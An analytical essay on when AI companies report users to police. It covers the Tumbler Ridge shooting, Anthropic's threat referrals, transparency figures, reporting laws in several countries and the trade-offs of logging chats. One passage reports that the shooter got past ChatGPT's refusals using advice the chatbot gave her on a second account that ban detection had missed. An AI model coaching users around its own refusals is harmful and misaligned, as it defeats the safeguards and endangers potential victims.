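On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before shooting herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after it learned of the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police too.

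Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives two weeks after the attack. On 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would report the first account if the company discovered it today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly in April. But British Columbia is suing the company. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised.

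ChatGPT refused some of Van Rootselaar's requests, but there is no public evidence that a refusal led to the flag. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) interviewed Mark Follman, a *Mother Jones* journalist who had read large parts of Van Rootselaar's chat history. Follman found that the chatbot sometimes declined or pushed back, and that she got past these refusals using advice ChatGPT had given her on the second account. The refusals he describes therefore seem to have come after the June 2025 ban. O'Leary attributes the discovery of the first account to an automated system but does not explain what triggered it.

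It is also unclear whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to tell Follman. On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT about when shootings happen during school hours. If the systems never flagged the account, detection failed, and looser referral criteria would not have helped. The problem was in the review if somebody saw a flag and dismissed it.

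OpenAI has resisted giving Canadian authorities the records that might settle this. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner first asked for information in February and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The chats that a California judge ordered released in December may show more of what Van Rootselaar wrote, but they may not include OpenAI's internal flags.

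### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI published an outline of its process on 28 April 2026. After an automated flag and a review in context, most cases end with a dismissal or a ban that OpenAI discloses only to the user. Staff investigate a small number with signs of serious real-world harm in more detail. They rate the overall risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

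OpenAI did not publish the structured criteria. It lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but the outline includes no way to contest a referral.

The main change since June 2025 is that a user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Suppose a 17-year-old spends four nights describing how he would shoot the people who bullied him, but doesn't name his school, mention a gun he owns or give a date. A reviewer looking for "credible and imminent planning", which O'Leary says OpenAI did not find in Van Rootselaar's first account, would probably not refer him. Under the revised criteria, the reviewer can refer him if the conversations as a whole suggest that he may soon hurt someone.

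The risk still has to be imminent and credible. But if the user has given no date, a reviewer can judge imminence only from indirect signs, such as how his mood and language have changed over the four nights, and so ends up assessing the boy more than his plan. This approach should catch some attackers who keep their plans to themselves, but it will also flag more people who are angry, ill or writing fiction.

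OpenAI may have made this change before the shooting. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". She did not mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. If staff had reviewed the previous year's bans for violence, they might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. This is one of the better arguments for keeping records of serious cases after a ban.

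OpenAI's assurance that it would report the same account today is hard to test, because its staff now know what she did. A fairer test would mix her first account with thousands of others that OpenAI flagged for violence, remove the names, and ask reviewers who had never seen them which ones to refer under the new criteria. The criteria would be impressive if the reviewers picked hers and only four others, but if they picked 3,000 others as well, the police would probably have treated her as one of many.

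Geist, the law professor who opposes mandatory monitoring of chats, told BetaKit that OpenAI's original approach "sounds quite reasonable" from what he had heard, though he accepted that, in hindsight, a report would have been good.

### Anthropic's referrals in 2026

Early on 26 September, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report cited in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content. The messages were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement.

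Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). The woman's lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff may read flagged chats, and that this is how the sheriff learned of the threat. If a court agreed with the prosecutors, the company's monitoring would be part of what made her words a crime.

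In the San Francisco case, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and notified the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts this from a police report obtained by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. By 4 September, police had not arrested him and he faced no charge.

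Nobody who believed that a man with a rifle was on his way to kill Amodei would have waited until Tuesday. Perhaps nobody read the message until after the weekend, or somebody read it and doubted it.

Anthropic gave police the man's identity but not his messages, citing an internal policy, according to The American Prospect. An Anthropic employee told officers that he was not worried for his own safety but that the company took threats seriously and wanted a record of the incident. It is reasonable for a threatened company to want a record, but that is a much lower standard for reporting a user than an imminent risk to life.

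More cases emerged in December. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records that the Standard reviewed. Anthropic made at least nine reports to San Francisco police during the year about threats to its staff. Five of those reports were about messages to Claude or the company's customer support service, including the threat to Amodei. In all five, Anthropic gave police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

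One of these users threatened on 29 July to bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic filed its report the next day, after the stated time had passed without an attack, and its analyst told police he did not find the threat credible. In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and considered the threat credible, though he noted that Anthropic had no office in Oklahoma. The man later said Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" in reporting him.

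The Oklahoma man also said he still uses Claude. Anthropic seems to have left his account open after an employee judged his threat credible, but it banned the man who threatened Amodei. There may be good reasons for the difference, but outsiders have no published rule to check it against.

In the most recent case, a South Korean man in his forties, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Moon (2026), in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*, reports that Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced the man through his network address and arrived at his apartment on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives, and he told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

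Police in Namyangju, the man's city, confirmed the search to the AFP news agency, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). They closed the case after finding nothing dangerous. Moon had reported a day earlier that the police were still considering whether a threat typed privately to a chatbot could be a crime.

### What Anthropic has published about its threshold

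Anthropic has published when it may share data with the police, but not a detailed threshold for reporting a user. Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September, it may share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. TechSpot describes a narrower standard, under which Anthropic may share user information in limited emergencies to prevent death or serious physical injury. A threat to smash the windows of an empty office might meet the first standard but not the second.

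Both standards allow Anthropic to report someone but don't say when it will. Brinsa accepts that the company had reason to act in the Florida and San Francisco cases. He objects that outsiders can't learn who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that don't lead to a report. OpenAI's outline covers some of those points, but it, too, omits the criteria reviewers use.

Anthropic also follows some people over time. The American Prospect quotes a statement to the Wall Street Journal in July about a "person-of-interest process" for catching "escalation patterns early". Several people the company reported to police were already on its security team's list. The process could make referrals more accurate, but it could also leave someone on a list because of an old joke. Anthropic would have to give entries an expiry date to prevent that, and it has not announced one.

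At least six of the seven known referrals from Anthropic chats concerned threats to the company or its people. In those cases Anthropic was judging threats against itself, which gave it a reason to err on the side of reporting. But this pattern may owe a lot to where the journalists looked. San Francisco's police records would include threats to a San Francisco company, while a report about a threatened school in Ohio would go to another police force.

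### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on legal requests and child safety, but neither publishes how many users it voluntarily reports to the police over threats of violence. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and its earlier report on government requests with Anthropic's enforcement figures.

| | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
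|---|---|---|---|
| Government requests for the content of chats | 75 | 146 | In a separate report |
| Government requests for other account data | 224 | 620 | In a separate report |
| Emergency requests from governments | 10 | 28 | In a separate report |
| Pieces of content reported to the American child-protection clearing house | In a separate report | 126,226 | 5,005 |
| Voluntary referrals over threats of violence | Not published | Not published | Not published |

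Government requests to OpenAI rose quickly in the first half of 2026, but the authorities initiate these requests, so they don't measure how often the company chooses to report users. Emergency requests also come from the authorities, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten it received in the second half of 2025. A case could count as both a referral and a request if the company reported someone and the police then asked for the full conversation.

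The nine reports to San Francisco police are the only published count of Anthropic's referrals to any force, and it comes from police records, not from the company. Four of the nine did not involve chats. A useful annual report from either company would also include:

- how many accounts staff considered for referral, and how many they reported;
- how long each report took after the user wrote the message;
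- what the police found, including how many cases they closed without action;
- how many users whom staff decided not to report were later found to have hurt someone.

The companies could publish most of this without identifying anyone, though they would need police forces to tell them how cases ended. The last figure would always be incomplete. OpenAI learned about Van Rootselaar because her name was in the news, but it might never hear about a user who beat his former partner.

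### Weighing a missed attack against a mistaken visit

A missed attack can kill many people, while a mistaken referral usually means a frightening police visit for someone harmless, though the harm can be much worse. Officers who expect a bomb or a rifle come prepared to use force, and a person in a mental health crisis may react badly to them. Neighbours may see the visit, and a remark meant as a joke may lead to a criminal charge.

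One way to compare the two errors is to refer a user when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

p × s × A > (1 − p) × V

Here p is the probability that the user will attack, s is the chance that a referral would prevent the attack, A is the harm of the attack and V is the harm of a mistaken visit. Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit and a referral would prevent one attack in four. The company should then report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.4 percent. At that threshold, police would visit 250 harmless people for every attacker, and 1,000 for every attack they prevented.

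These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might reasonably report someone who is very probably harmless. Many people would consider a school shooting more than 1,000 times as bad as a police visit, which would lower the threshold further. So Anthropic's report about the Korean man may have been reasonable even though he was no danger.

The formula treats referrals as independent, but they probably aren't if there are many. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users met the criteria in a year, OpenAI would make 8,000 referrals. If most turned out to be jokes, police would take later ones less seriously, so s would fall. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people write to chatbots, including messages from people with mental health problems. Users who hear about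 police visits may also stop confiding violent thoughts, and then nobody would have a chance to talk them down or report them.

Companies can reduce the harm from mistaken referrals, even if they make just as many, by giving the police enough of the conversation to judge it for themselves. Withholding the messages, as Anthropic did in San Francisco, protects the user's privacy but forces officers to rely on the company's summary. In the Korean case, local reports say Anthropic forwarded the man's message. If officers could also see that he had been complaining about Claude's answers just before the threat, they might decide to phone him first. The referral should also tell them whether the company's staff believe the threat.

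Faster review would help with genuine threats. The July bomb threat was for that same afternoon, so a report the next day could not have prevented an attack. A company will struggle to justify referrals as a way to prevent imminent violence if it can't have someone read its most serious flags within an hour or so, including at weekends.

Some cases need help from someone other than the police. OpenAI has promised to direct Canadians in distress to local services. It may notify parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's if reviewers find signs of acute distress, and in April it planned to let adults choose a trusted contact. These measures suit people who may hurt themselves, or whose anger has not become a threat. They could be dangerous if the user is angry with their family, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and brother.

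### Why hacking and weapons requests are different

The referrals described so far involved people who threatened violence, usually against a target police could identify. Officers in Florida knew which building the woman had named and where she lived. They could assess the danger by talking to her and checking for a gun.

A threat also often contains no request that the model could refuse. The Florida woman made a statement, not a request, and investigators attributed its discovery to monitoring for threatening content. No published account of Anthropic's referrals traces one to a refusal.

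Attempted hacking produces refusals more often, but it is harder to refer to the police. Suppose a model declines to help someone break into a hospital's network. The user could be a criminal, a security tester hired by the hospital, or a thief with a stolen access key. If the key was stolen, a referral might send the police to its owner. The Korean police traced their suspect through his network address, but a careful attacker will disguise that address or work from a country that won't cooperate.

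The AI company may also see only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that threat actors rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. A specialist cybercrime unit that can combine reports from several companies is therefore a better place to send a report than a local police station.

If the log names the hospital, the AI company can warn the hospital before deciding whether to involve the police. The hospital's security team would know whether it had hired a tester and could look for an intruder at once. The company doesn't need to give the hospital the user's name.

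Weapons requests pose a different problem, because the possible harm is enormous but the requests often name no victim. By the formula above, a large enough A can justify acting on a small p. But the police can prevent an attack only if they can find the person and work out what he intends, and a refused question about a toxin is seldom enough for them to do either. In the chikungunya case, local police could not have investigated a foreign military institute, so Anthropic's warnings to governments and other AI companies were probably more useful than a police report.

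Some weapons requests should count as threats of violence, even when the user has threatened no one. If a user asks about explosives and then about the daily timetable of a particular school, the school is a possible target. Reviewers should consider an urgent referral to the police whether or not the model answered him.

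## What the law requires companies to report

OpenAI did not break Canadian law when it decided not to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a Minnesota law journal, Van Dort concludes that OpenAI would not have broken American law either. Both countries let a company report a user who seems about to kill someone, but neither requires it.

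Three kinds of rule are easy to confuse. A duty to report requires a company to tell the authorities about something it has found. Permission to report allows it to tell them, usually as an exception to a privacy rule. A duty to search requires it to look in the first place. Laws often include one of these rules without the others, as the table shows.

| Law | What a company must report | What it may report | Whether it must search |
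|---|---|---|---|
| US child-protection statute (18 U.S.C. 2258A) | Apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking and enticement of minors, once it knows of them | Planned or imminent offences involving abuse material | No |
| US Stored Communications Act | Nothing | Emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, with some other exceptions | No |
| Twelve US state laws on companion chatbots | No police report among their common duties | Left to other laws | Must detect talk of suicide or self-harm, and in several states of violence |
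| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, if the company is a hosting service | Left to privacy law | No general duty |
| Canada, law in force | Child sexual abuse material | Emergencies that threaten life, health or security | No |
| Canada, Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Its criteria for notifying police and its totals, to a regulator | Guidelines would advise when to notify police | No general duty, but it must respond when users express an intention to kill or seriously injure |

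### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online service must report apparent child sexual abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The report goes to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards it to the police. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, so a written conversation can be reportable even if it contains no image. Companies may also report a user who only seems to be planning an offence involving abuse material, but they don't have to.

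A company that files a report must preserve the reported material for a year. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* puts the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report at $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and $600,000 for smaller ones. The preservation rule applies only to what the company reports, so it doesn't require the company to keep a refused question about explosives.

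The statute doesn't require companies to monitor users or scan their messages. A company that does neither will rarely have the "actual knowledge" that triggers the duty to report.

It is also unclear whether the statute covers chatbots. It applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, two categories that Congress defined in 1986, and a chatbot may be neither. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both file reports. A refused written request for an abusive image is a harder case because the service has produced nothing, though American law also punishes some attempts. A cautious company would probably report the request.

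### Permission to report a threat

The Stored Communications Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, limits what companies may disclose, but it lets a company tell a government body when it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

Anthropic's report about the Florida woman fits this exception well, since she had named a building and mentioned a new gun. The July bomb threat is a poor fit because Anthropic reported it a day late and its own analyst doubted the threat. The company might instead rely on another exception, for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but that would cover a threat to Anthropic's headquarters and not one to a school.

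Another exception lets a company give the police messages that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime. A company that scans every conversation for crime would struggle to show that it obtained them inadvertently. If someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a small shop's payment system and nobody's life is at risk, the act might therefore stop the company from sending the messages to the police. The company could argue that users consented to such disclosures in its terms of service, or that it is the recipient of the messages and can share them as freely as anyone who receives a letter.

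These limits matter only if the act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argued in March that it does, but in December Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown this. If courts rule that the act doesn't apply, companies would no longer need an exception to report users, though their own privacy policies and other privacy laws would still bind them. Until the courts settle the question, a company that reports only genuine emergencies is legally safe whether or not the act applies.

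### Why compelled searches can backfire

Congress could try to close the gap in the child-protection statute by requiring companies to search every conversation. The main legal obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting for their own reasons. When OpenAI scans chats to enforce its usage policy and then reports what it finds, courts would normally treat the scan as a private search.

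If a statute required the scan, a defendant could argue that OpenAI had acted as a government agent and searched his messages without a warrant. A judge who agreed could exclude the messages from the trial, along with evidence the police found because of them. The statute could therefore make some attackers harder to convict.

This problem can arise even without a direct government order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, railways to test workers for drugs. The court held that the government had encouraged the tests strongly enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, but upheld them as reasonable. A law on chatbots might survive too, but prosecutors would first have to convince a court that it was reasonable.

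Whether a company employee reads a conversation before the police do can also affect a prosecution. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court in California ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have been more lenient toward investigators in similar cases. If an AI company sent the police a chat that only a classifier had scored, a defence lawyer could cite *Wilson*. Human review before a referral therefore protects the prosecution as well as the user.

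### State laws on users in crisis

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

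All twelve require companies to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or intent to self-harm, and for directing that user to crisis services. Several protocols must also cover other dangers, including violence against others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the company must use clinical expertise to decide what more the chatbot should do if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

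These laws are almost the reverse of the federal child-protection statute. A company must look for people in crisis, but it can help them without involving the police. Because the state requires this detection, a defendant whose chat later reached the police might also raise the Fourth Amendment argument. Prosecutors could answer that the law was meant to help him, not to gather evidence.

A California bill, AB 1988, would go further by requiring a person to read some conversations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot that he wants to hurt his brother. The company's system would have to judge the statement in context, not just by keywords. If it seemed credible, the chatbot would show him a warning and a crisis line number. If he made a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop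 replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and recorded a decision.

The moderator could end the pause, close the account or notify the authorities, depending on the company's published policy. The bill would not require any of these actions. It reached the state Senate in May, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

Under this approach, the company would have to detect the man's statement and stop the conversation, even if the statement contained no request to refuse. A refused request for malware would require nothing of the company unless it also suggested that he meant to hurt someone.

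### Lawsuits and the duty to warn

Even without a reporting statute, a court might hold a company liable for staying silent. Many of the lawsuits on the California committee's list of chatbot-linked harms blame what a chatbot said, such as messages that encouraged a user's delusions. A company can also be accused of failing to alert somebody. One lawsuit concerns a 26-year-old Florida man who described his preparations for suicide to ChatGPT. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who accuse OpenAI of negligence, can point to the employees who wanted to call the police.

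American law doesn't usually make one person liable for failing to prevent another's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at the university's clinic that he intended to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her two months later.

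California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim if the therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

Users increasingly tell chatbots what they might once have told a therapist, and OpenAI's reviewers had judged Van Rootselaar's messages serious enough to ban her. But the analogy has weaknesses, because the court based the duty on the therapist-patient relationship and on professional standards for judging who is dangerous. An AI company has no comparable standards to follow, and its employees have never assessed most of its hundreds of millions of users.

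The victim must also be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The same court found no duty to warn because he had not named a particular child. A claim over the sheriff's office threat would pass this test more easily than one over violent scenarios with no stated target.

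A duty based on what a company knows could also discourage it from looking. A plaintiff can argue much more easily that a company understood the danger if a dozen employees discussed a user's messages than if an automated flag expired unread. A court could reduce this incentive by asking what the company should have known, but it would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. Corley's December ruling on sealing the Tumbler Ridge records did not address these questions.

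### Threats to life under European law

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to report some threats. The duty applies when a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely. The service must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities where it is based or Europol, the EU's police agency.

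Van Dort describes Article 18 as a duty on large online platforms, but it covers hosting services of any size. Its threshold for reporting is also lower than OpenAI's, because it requires only a suspicion rather than a credible and imminent risk.

The harder question is whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text does not mention chatbots. It defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. At least the user's half of a saved ChatGPT conversation seems to fit that definition, and an uploaded file fits better. OpenAI could argue that storage is incidental because people use ChatGPT to get answers, which the company's own model writes.

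An abuse-monitoring log fits the definition less well because the company keeps it for its own purposes, not at the user's request. The duty might therefore apply to a threat in an Irish student's saved chat history but not to the same threat in a log that a developer's app generated. A company that has read a serious threat would be unwise to rely on that distinction, especially as reporting the threat could save a life.

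Article 18 does not require companies to search for possible crimes. Another article of the act rules out any general obligation to monitor users. According to the introductory notes, the act also gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. A company that profiles users for this purpose needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's privacy law lets companies disclose personal information in an emergency, and a separate law requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. Neither law requires companies to report a planned shooting. On 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026).

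The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large chatbot services as well as social media. It covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. ChatGPT would probably qualify, while a hospital's internal tool would not. The government would set the minimum number of users later.

The commission would have to issue guidelines on when a service "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test doesn't mention imminence, which was central to OpenAI's decision in 2025, so guidelines based on it might well have recommended reporting Van Rootselaar. But the bill contains no general duty to report a user when the guidelines recommend it.

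Each chatbot service would also have to give the commission a digital safety plan. The plan would have to include the criteria, "if any", that the service uses to decide whether to notify the police, how many times it has done so, which forces it told and in what circumstances. This would produce a count of voluntary referrals, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now publishes. The public version would have to leave out the circumstances of each notification, and the company could also withhold confidential technical information, which it might argue includes its thresholds.

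The words "if any" are a larger weakness, because a company with no criteria could comply by disclosing that it had none.

If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Luke Neilson, of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues in an Epoch Times opinion article that companies would have to monitor everything to do this. The bill doesn't require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but he has a point, because a chatbot can't respond to a threat it doesn't recognise. However, the chatbot could recognise a threat and respond within the conversation without storing a flag or showing the messages to staff.

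Neilson also suggests that the crisis service might be the police. The bill would require the chatbot to refer the user to help, but it would not require the chatbot to send the conversation to anyone.

C-34 would make social media companies keep violent or terrorist content for a year after they take it down, and then usually destroy it. The bill as introduced has no matching rule for chatbot conversations. If OpenAI banned another user like Van Rootselaar, the bill would not specifically require the company to preserve that user's messages, though OpenAI would have to keep whatever records the commission needed to check its compliance.

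British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it left out a requirement her government had asked for, that AI companies report violent content to the police. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, told her the guidelines would set out companies' responsibilities.

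In early December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller said he was open to changes. Even if the bill passes quickly, Torys expects a long wait, according to its *Bill C-34* (2026), because the government must first set up the commission and consult the public on its regulations.

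### Whether reporting should be mandatory

Van Dort argues for a reporting duty modelled on the American rules for child abuse material. Companies would send a tipline the serious threats that their algorithms flag, and independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. She thinks this would relieve companies of decisions they are badly placed to make and keep police from visiting people unnecessarily. The duty would also apply to companies that now report nobody.

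The comparison is flawed in practice because threats have to be interpreted. Software can recognise a known abuse image by matching it to a database, and a person can usually confirm the match by looking. But when the South Korean man and the Florida woman each wrote that they would attack a building, only further investigation could show whether either meant it.

Reporting automated flags would also overwhelm the experts. If a threat detector had the same error rates as Reflection AI's hacking detector, and 1 conversation in 1,000 contained a real threat, about 98 percent of the reports would be false alarms. Outsiders would have to read those conversations to dismiss them, which would greatly reduce users' privacy.

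Companies might over-report even if the law required them to review flags first. A company that thinks only about its own costs will file a report when

p × F > c

where p is the chance that a regulator would later penalise it for not reporting, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. With the American maximum of $850,000 for a first failure and an assumed cost of $50, it would report anything with more than about a 1 in 17,000 chance of leading to a fine. The formula leaves out the harm of a mistaken police visit, because the user bears it. C-34's penalties would be far larger, up to 5 percent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys. Neilson argues that fines on this scale would push companies to report doubtful cases even without a duty to do so.

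Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by punishing only companies that knowingly fail to report, as the child-protection statute does. A company would then face less legal risk if it did not review its flags. Requiring companies to report whatever they should have noticed would remove that advantage, but it would come close to requiring them to search.

In the Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, predicts that a legal minimum would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. She wants police to hear about serious threats that aren't yet imminent, but warns that they can't handle every suspicion. Canada considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after strong opposition.

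Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, prefer regulating the companies' decisions to mandatory reporting, which they think relies entirely on a last resort. They accept that unnecessary police visits could hurt young people, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for not reporting, but object that OpenAI alone decided how to weigh that risk. They want companies to tell a regulator how they flag content and when they escalate it, and to assess and reduce the risks in their products.

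The warrant requirement in EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would restrict reporting rather than require it. Any legislature that adopted it would need a clear exception for emergencies. Otherwise, a company might have to wait for a judge's approval before reporting a user who was on the way to attack a school.

Publishing the threshold OpenAI was already using would not by itself have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, but it would have let Canadian officials challenge that threshold before the shooting. Published criteria would also produce the evidence needed to design a sensible duty to report, such as how often companies refer people and how often the police find a real danger. It would therefore be better to require criteria and totals now, without C-34's "if any", and to add a narrow duty to report once those figures exist. That duty could apply when a trained reviewer has concluded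 that a user poses a serious threat to someone's life. It would change little at companies that already report such cases, but it would require every company to do so.

### Refused hacking and weapons requests

None of these laws automatically requires companies to report a refused hacking or weapons request. Under Article 18, the apparent plan behind a request for help poisoning a named person could create a suspicion that a hosting service must report, whether or not the request was refused. A request for help breaking into a hospital's network might also qualify if the break-in would put patients at risk, but a general question about malware would not.

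Other reporting rules for AI developers cover dangerous model failures and capabilities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a federal bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. A model that refuses to help with a weapon is normally working as its developer intended, so the refusal is not an incident of this kind.

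Some countries also have criminal laws that require people to report certain planned crimes. Britain makes it an offence to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that could help prevent an act of terrorism. Germany punishes people who receive credible information about a planned murder and tell neither the authorities nor the intended victim in time. An employee who reads a request in which a user asks for help making a bomb and names a target could fall under either law, whether or not the model refused.

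## Whether logging deters attackers or sends them to open-weight models

Reporting laws and company logs affect only people who use a monitored service. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network can download an open-weight model, run it at home and leave no record with any AI company. Critics of logging can argue that it sends attackers to unmonitored models. Supporters can reply that many attackers seem to keep using monitored services, and that monitoring may make some of them give up.

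### Leaving over a refusal or over a log

Suppose a chatbot refuses two people's requests to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first person still wants the program, so he downloads an open-weight model that evening. He would have done so even if the company had deleted his request at once. The second person plans to keep trying the chatbot, but then reads that the company keeps refused requests and may report users to the police, so she switches to the open-weight model too.

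Only her departure counts against logging. A company that stopped logging but went on refusing would still have lost him.

A simple model shows how many departures like hers it would take for logging to do more harm than good. It measures harm on a scale where 1 is what an average attacker could do with the best AI model if it never refused:

- s is the harm the attacker still achieves on a company's service that refuses but does not log;
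- p is the share of that harm that logging prevents, for example through bans and warnings to victims;
- r is the harm the attacker achieves with an open-weight model;
- d is the share of attackers who leave because of logging.

Without logging, the average harm is s. With logging, it becomes

(1 − d) × s × (1 − p) + d × r

The first part comes from attackers who stay and the second from those who leave. If r is greater than s, logging raises total harm once

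d > (s × p) / (r − s × (1 − p))

If s = 0.3, p = 0.3 and r = 0.8, logging cuts the harm from each attacker who stays from 0.30 to 0.21, but the harm from each one who leaves rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Total harm rises once more than about 15 percent leave. The average harm per attacker falls to 0.27 if 10 percent leave and rises to 0.33 if 20 percent do.

In this example, if r is below 0.21, each departure reduces harm, because the attacker has swapped a monitored tool for a much less capable one. If r is between 0.21 and 0.30, each departure adds some harm, but total harm is still lower than it would be without logging, even if every attacker leaves.

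| s | p | r | Logging raises harm if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6% |
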